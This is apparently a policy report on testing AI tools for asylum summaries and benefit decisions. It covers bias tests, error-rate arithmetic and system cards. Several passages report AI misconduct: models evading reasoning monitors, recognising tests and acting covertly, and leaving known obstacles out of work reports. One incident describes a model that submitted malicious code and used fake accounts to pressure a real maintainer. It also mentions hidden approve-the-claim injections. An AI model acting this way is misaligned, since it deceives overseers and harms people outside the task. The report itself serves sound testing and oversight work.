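Two competent social workers could summarise the same file well in different words, so a tester has no single right answer to score against. Paired records remove the need for one, because the tester only has to check whether the summaries of the two records are equally informative about the same needs. The method also avoids the problem with the Dutch childcare benefits records, because it does not treat any official's past decision as correct.

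The test does not detect a vital fact that the model leaves out of both summaries. A difference within one pair may also be due to chance, so a tester should summarise each version several times. The scoring software needs testing too. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is and rejected one because it gave different scores to the original descriptions when only the sex had changed.

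No care worker read the summaries, so the study does not show that women would have received less care. It also used short descriptions and fairly small models, and did not test the products that councils buy. More than half of English councils use language models in social work, according to Lepone (2025). The large difference between Gemma and Llama 3 is a good reason for each council to run this test on its own product.

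Some characteristics are hard to change in an asylum interview without also changing the facts of the claim. If a tester changes the claimant's nationality, the danger they face at home changes too, so the summaries should differ. A tester could instead change something that should not affect the summary, such as the fluency of the English in the answers, while keeping every fact.

Where the right answer is known, a tester can also measure whether the model is more accurate for one group than another. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports such a test of GPT-4o. The researchers changed the patient's sex in 50 hospital notes, asked the model for likely diagnoses and compared its answers with the diagnoses recorded at discharge. They tested each version of a note an average of 100 times, for 10,000 prompts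 in total, which helps to separate bias from chance.

Casework rarely has a known correct answer against which to check a model's output. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports on a child welfare agency outside the UK, where researchers tested how well a language model could identify a family's progress from case notes. They compared its results with labels that people had assigned by hand, using the provincial ministry's guidelines to define progress. The researchers acknowledge that this measures progress as the workers recorded it. If a worker never recorded that a parent had stopped drinking, the model's result could match the human label and both could be wrong about the family.

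### Whether a summary is low risk because an official decides

The Home Office defends the asylum tools mainly by saying that they do not decide claims. In a second written answer, Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. If officials read the transcript carefully, a gap in the summary should do little harm.

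Suppose that a department decides 1,000 claims, and 50 of the summaries (5%) omit a fact that could change the decision. If officials notice half of the omissions, 25 decisions rest on an incomplete file. If the missing fact would have changed the outcome in one in five of those cases, five people get the wrong decision. A pilot with 334 cases would include about eight incomplete files and one or two wrong decisions. A check on a sample of decisions could easily miss these, and the pilot would still show large time savings.

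The result depends heavily on how many omissions officials notice. If they notice only a fifth, 40 decisions rest on an incomplete file. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were time officials had previously spent reviewing the transcript. An official who still reads it as closely as before will catch more omissions but save less time. The pilot's summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them slow to check.

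The conflict may be smaller when the official reading a summary also held the interview, because they may remember what the summary leaves out. Officials in the pilot said that a summary refreshed their memory of a case. But people typically leave the job after about 11 months, according to Tuckett, so some claims will pass to an official who did not hold the interview.

Officials also miss facts without AI. If they overlooked a material fact in 4% of claims when they had only the transcript, they would make 40 of every 1,000 decisions on incomplete information, and the tool in the first example would reduce that to 25. The pilot's published results lack the figures needed to tell whether the tool raises or lowers the number of such decisions.

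A deployer can use a shadow run to measure how often summaries omit material facts and how often officials notice. To measure omissions, a specialist should list the material facts from the transcript before seeing the summary, because a fluent summary may lead them to overlook facts it omits. To test whether officials notice omissions, testers can delete a material fact from some sound summaries. Other officials should decide the same cases from the transcript alone, for comparison.

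Claimants are the people most likely to know what the summary leaves out. They can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they never see the summary, and the Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them it has used AI. Before deciding, the department could send the summary to a random sample of claimants and their lawyers and ask them what is missing.

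## How the standard carries over to frontier models

Each of the asylum tools does one job. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It could read a benefit claim, look up the rules, work out the award and write the letter, and also help someone else debug a website. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" and GPT-6.2 Sol as one for "everyday work". Nobody could test everything those descriptions cover, so people disagree about whether testing before use still makes sense.

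### Whether such a model can be tested at all

One answer is to rely mainly on monitoring. This has some merit, because no affordable test can reliably find very rare faults. If one draft letter in 20,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a test of 2,000 drafts will miss it about nine times in ten, but an office that sends 60,000 letters a year will send about three with such a mistake. Suppliers also monitor their models on a scale that no benefits office could match. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, says that the company monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools for behaviour that goes against what people intended.

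But a supplier's monitor is designed to detect misconduct, so it may miss a letter that deducts the wrong income, which looks like ordinary work. Monitoring may also be getting less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

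The other answer is that an office can test a model for a narrow use as it would test any other tool. An office that wants drafts for one benefit only needs to know how often those drafts are wrong, and specialists can establish that by deciding the same claims themselves. This is right as long as officials can use the model only for those drafts. If they have an open chat window, they will soon ask the model for things that nobody tested, and the office will depend on monitoring after all.

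### The evidence list, item by item

Most of the list survives for a narrow use, but some items need a different test and one loses part of its content.

1. A purpose and a pass mark. This holds, and the deployer has to write both, because the supplier of a general-purpose model cannot know what each customer will do with it. The deployer also has to build the purpose into the tool, through fixed instructions and limits on what officials can ask.

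2. Test data that resemble the cases to come. An office can still test the model on its own files, but it cannot inspect the data from which the model learned. Often its supplier cannot either. Companies that build on someone else's model told Kuehnert and colleagues that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to describe its training data. The loss is tolerable, because error rates matter more than training data. But a model may have seen published tribunal decisions in training and remember the outcomes, so recent, unpublished files make a better test.

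3. Error rates for each group, at the threshold in use. A draft letter has no score and therefore no threshold. The deployer has to fix the model's settings instead: the version, the instructions, the documents it can search and how long it may reason before answering. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting and capability at the highest, so neither set of results describes an office that uses a setting in between. The way officials phrase requests matters too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by AISI in which the user's phrasing substantially changed how models behaved. The office also needs separate rates for wrong awards, missing facts and invented ones, since a single figure would hide which kind is common.

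4. A comparison with the existing process. This holds unchanged. A laboratory usually compares a new model with its last one, but the office has to compare it with its own officials.

5. A shadow run. This holds for drafts. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions along the way, needs a copy of the case system to work in, so that nothing it does reaches a claimant. Testers should score the finished task as well as the steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes only 82% of cases without an error.

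6. A live pilot with stopping rules. This holds, but an agent also needs limits on its actions. For example, it could prepare a change to somebody's payments but not make the change until an official approves it.

7. Independent checking and publication. This needs dividing up. An outside laboratory can test the model for everyone, but somebody also has to check each office's own tool, with its own instructions and staff.

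8. Retesting after any change. This is the hardest item to keep up with. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published safety information on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, an October update to Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

A test can go out of date even before a model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused a set of requests it should have refused. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A reader who knew only that someone had tested "GPT-6.2 Astra" could not tell which result applied to the product on sale.

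A deployer's contract should therefore fix the model version for a set period and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. The deployer also needs money for retesting. Legara and colleagues include a budget beyond the pilot among the conditions for judging whether an institution is ready, because a tool that works in a pilot can lapse when the project's funding ends.

### What a benefits office can learn from a system card

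A system card is the report an AI lab publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and often frank, but little of it concerns the work of a benefits office.

| What the office needs to know | What OpenAI tested | What the office still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model state facts correctly? | Conversations in which users had flagged a false statement | How often a draft misstates a claimant's file |
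| Can a document contain hidden instructions that steer it? | It resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% | Attacks placed in claim forms and letters |
| Does it stay within its permissions? | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Behaviour in a copy of the case system |
| Does it serve groups equally well? | Separate safety tests for users under 18 | Errors by sex, ethnicity and disability |
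| Does it apply benefit law correctly? | No test of benefit decisions | All of it |

In the second row, about one in 480 of OpenAI's attacks succeeded. If claimants or fraudsters hid instructions in 600 documents a year and succeeded at the same rate, about one attack a year would work. The office might accept that risk if an official checks every award, but not if the model can pay claims by itself.

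Other figures are harder to use. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for many of its safety tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also ran those tests without some of the safeguards that customers get. Both choices make sense for a laboratory looking for weaknesses, but the office cannot treat the results as a forecast. The simulated coding tasks come closest to a shadow run, though they copied the work of OpenAI's own staff.

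OpenAI also updated the card on 22 September, correcting GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test that it had originally set up wrongly. An office that relies on a card should record the date of the version it read and check for corrections.

Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This should worry a benefits office. If a model could not open a medical report and its fluent draft does not mention the problem, an official may assume that the model took the report into account. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduce these omissions. The office would have to write its own instructions and test whether they work as well.

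### Institutes and the duty to enquire

AISI tests models independently of the laboratories, but it investigates different questions from those a benefits office would ask. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its role as evaluating what frontier models can do and finding risks before they reach the public. To do this, it tests them under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that its results do not reflect performance in public use. AISI also tests whether models act as intended, but in particular settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases, but this result does not show whether the models would make errors in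 benefit letters.

Under the Bridges ruling, a British public body cannot delegate its equality duty to an institute, but it can use the institute's tests as evidence. An institute could run paired benefit files that differ only in the claimant's sex and publish the results for every council. Each council would still have to satisfy itself that the test covered its own model version, instructions and kind of claimant. No court appears to have ruled on how closely the test must match the council's use. A general finding that a model is safe to release would not be close enough, because the council would still not know whether the model's drafts served disabled women worse than disabled men.

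The EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models leave a similar gap because they do not require makers to measure errors in a particular public service. Since August 2025, makers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A public body that adapts a general-purpose tool to decide who qualifies for benefits can legally become its supplier and would then take on the supplier's testing duties, which apply from December 2027.

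### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as on real cases. Police face-matching software cannot tell a test volunteer from a passer-by, but some language models show signs of distinguishing a test from real use. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers look for these signs mainly by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably in a test, and by examining its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The separation is far from perfect, and a difference inside the model may not affect its behavior.

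The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, in which a model acted covertly more often when its reasoning about being tested was suppressed, and less often when such reasoning was added. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and co-authors, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The same paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one model's conduct because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

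*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when a model recognizes a test, it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. AISI (2026) reports that it encountered the second problem in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. No harm resulted.

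Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sound advice for a benefits office too, since a model that wrongly treats a software maintainer as fictional might do the same with a claimant.

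Newer models behaved better in this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

Testing before use is therefore still worthwhile, but a bad result is now stronger evidence than a good one. How much less a good result shows depends on what the office is testing. A model that misreads dates of birth probably does so whether or not it detects a test. Detecting a test is more likely to change its conduct, such as whether it reports a failed search or stays within its permissions.

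The office can make its tests harder to recognise by using real files in their ordinary format, without invented names or the word "test" in the instructions. A shadow run does this better than any prepared exam because it uses the claims that officials are currently deciding. The office should then compare the error rates in the shadow run and the live pilot. If the rate is much higher in the pilot, the model may have recognised the shadow run as a test, but the claims or the way officials use the tool may also have changed. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users, but only the laboratory, or an institute it lets in, is likely to have the access this requires.

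### An example: drafting benefit decisions

Suppose a department decides 60,000 claims a year for one disability benefit. It wants a frontier model to read each claim and draft the decision and the letter for an official to check and sign. The figures below are invented, except for the sample sizes, which follow from the formulas used for live trials.

#### Purpose and pass mark

The department limits the tool to new claims for this benefit and excludes appeals and suspected fraud. It keeps the model version, instructions, reasoning setting and searchable rulebook fixed. Specialists estimate that officials working alone make a material error, one that could change the award, in 4% of decisions. The department will reject the tool if the error rate for officials using its drafts is two percentage points higher, or if drafts for one group of claimants contain twice as many errors as drafts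 for another.

#### Tests on stored files

The department needs about 430 files per group to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. It takes that many from each of four groups, divided by sex and by whether the claimant's condition is mainly physical or mainly mental, for a total of 1,720 files. Two specialists decide each claim without seeing the draft or the original decision, and a third settles disagreements. This test would probably miss a difference between 5% and 7%, because detecting one that small would take about 2,200 files per group.

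The department then tests 500 of the files as paired records, changing only the claimant's name and sex or the fluency of the English. Five drafts of each version make 5,000 drafts in total. Software can compare the awards, so specialists need to read only the pairs that differ and a random sample of the rest.

Finally, testers prepare files with known traps, such as a medical report that will not open, a hidden instruction to approve the claim, or a rule that changed last month. In the first case, they count how many drafts mention the unreadable report. Even if all 100 drafts mention it, the true rate of failing to do so could still be as high as 3%.

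#### Shadow run

Over the next two months, the model drafts decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen current claims while officials decide them as usual, without seeing the drafts. Specialists judge the drafts against their own decisions.

In a separate exercise, other officials work on copies of files whose drafts contain 200 deliberate errors. If they catch 140, the true catch rate is probably between 63% and 76%. This rate could decide whether officials make fewer errors with the tool than without it. If 8% of drafts contain a material error and officials catch 70% of them, 2.4% of signed decisions will still contain one. If they catch only 40%, the figure is 4.8%, which is worse than the 4% expected when officials work alone.

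Legara and colleagues suggest treating readiness as a series of stages, so that an institution can be ready for a limited pilot but not for wider use. Here, if the catch rate is low, the department should not move to the next stage until it has changed the instructions, the screen or the time officials get for each claim.

#### Pilot and stopping rule

For the pilot, the department assigns 4,000 claims at random, half to officials with a draft and half to officials without one. Distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 6% one takes about 1,860 claims in each half. A quarter of the department's offices would handle 4,000 claims in a little over three months.

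A specialist checks every signed decision before the letter goes out, records any error and corrects it. This protects claimants from errors that officials would have let through, and the department still counts those errors. Officials may take less care if they know a specialist will check their work, but this affects both halves of the pilot.

The department suspends the pilot if officials using the tool's drafts wrongly refuse 11 people in the first 500 claims. Suppose that without the tool, officials would wrongly refuse 1% of claims, or about five in 500. If the drafts make no difference, chance will trigger the rule in about one in 70 pilots. If the drafts triple the rate of wrongful refusals, the rule will stop nearly nine in ten pilots.

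#### Cost

At an hour per review, specialists spend about 8,400 hours on the stored files, shadow run and pilot. If drafts save 20 minutes per claim, the department saves 20,000 hours a year and recovers that time in about five months. A council that decides 2,000 such claims a year would need more than 12 years, so councils would have to share the tests on stored files and run a joint pilot, or do without the tool.

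#### Retesting

The department retests after any change to the model version, instructions, reasoning setting, search sources or benefit rules. It also checks 100 randomly chosen signed decisions a month, including ones where the official accepted the draft unchanged. It retests if the error rate over three months reaches twice the pilot's, even if nobody has reported a change.

A retest costs much less than the first test because the specialists have already agreed on the right answers for the 1,720 files and need to update them only where the rules have changed. The new version writes new drafts for all the files, and specialists read the drafts with the wrong award, plus 300 others to check the facts and reasons. The department should withhold some files from the people who write the instructions, who might otherwise write instructions that improve the drafts only for the test files. If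 the model will now take actions as well as write drafts, the officials' job has changed, so the department needs a new shadow run and pilot.

If the supplier withdraws the old version before the retest is finished, officials should go back to writing decisions themselves. They can do that only if the department has kept enough staff who know how.
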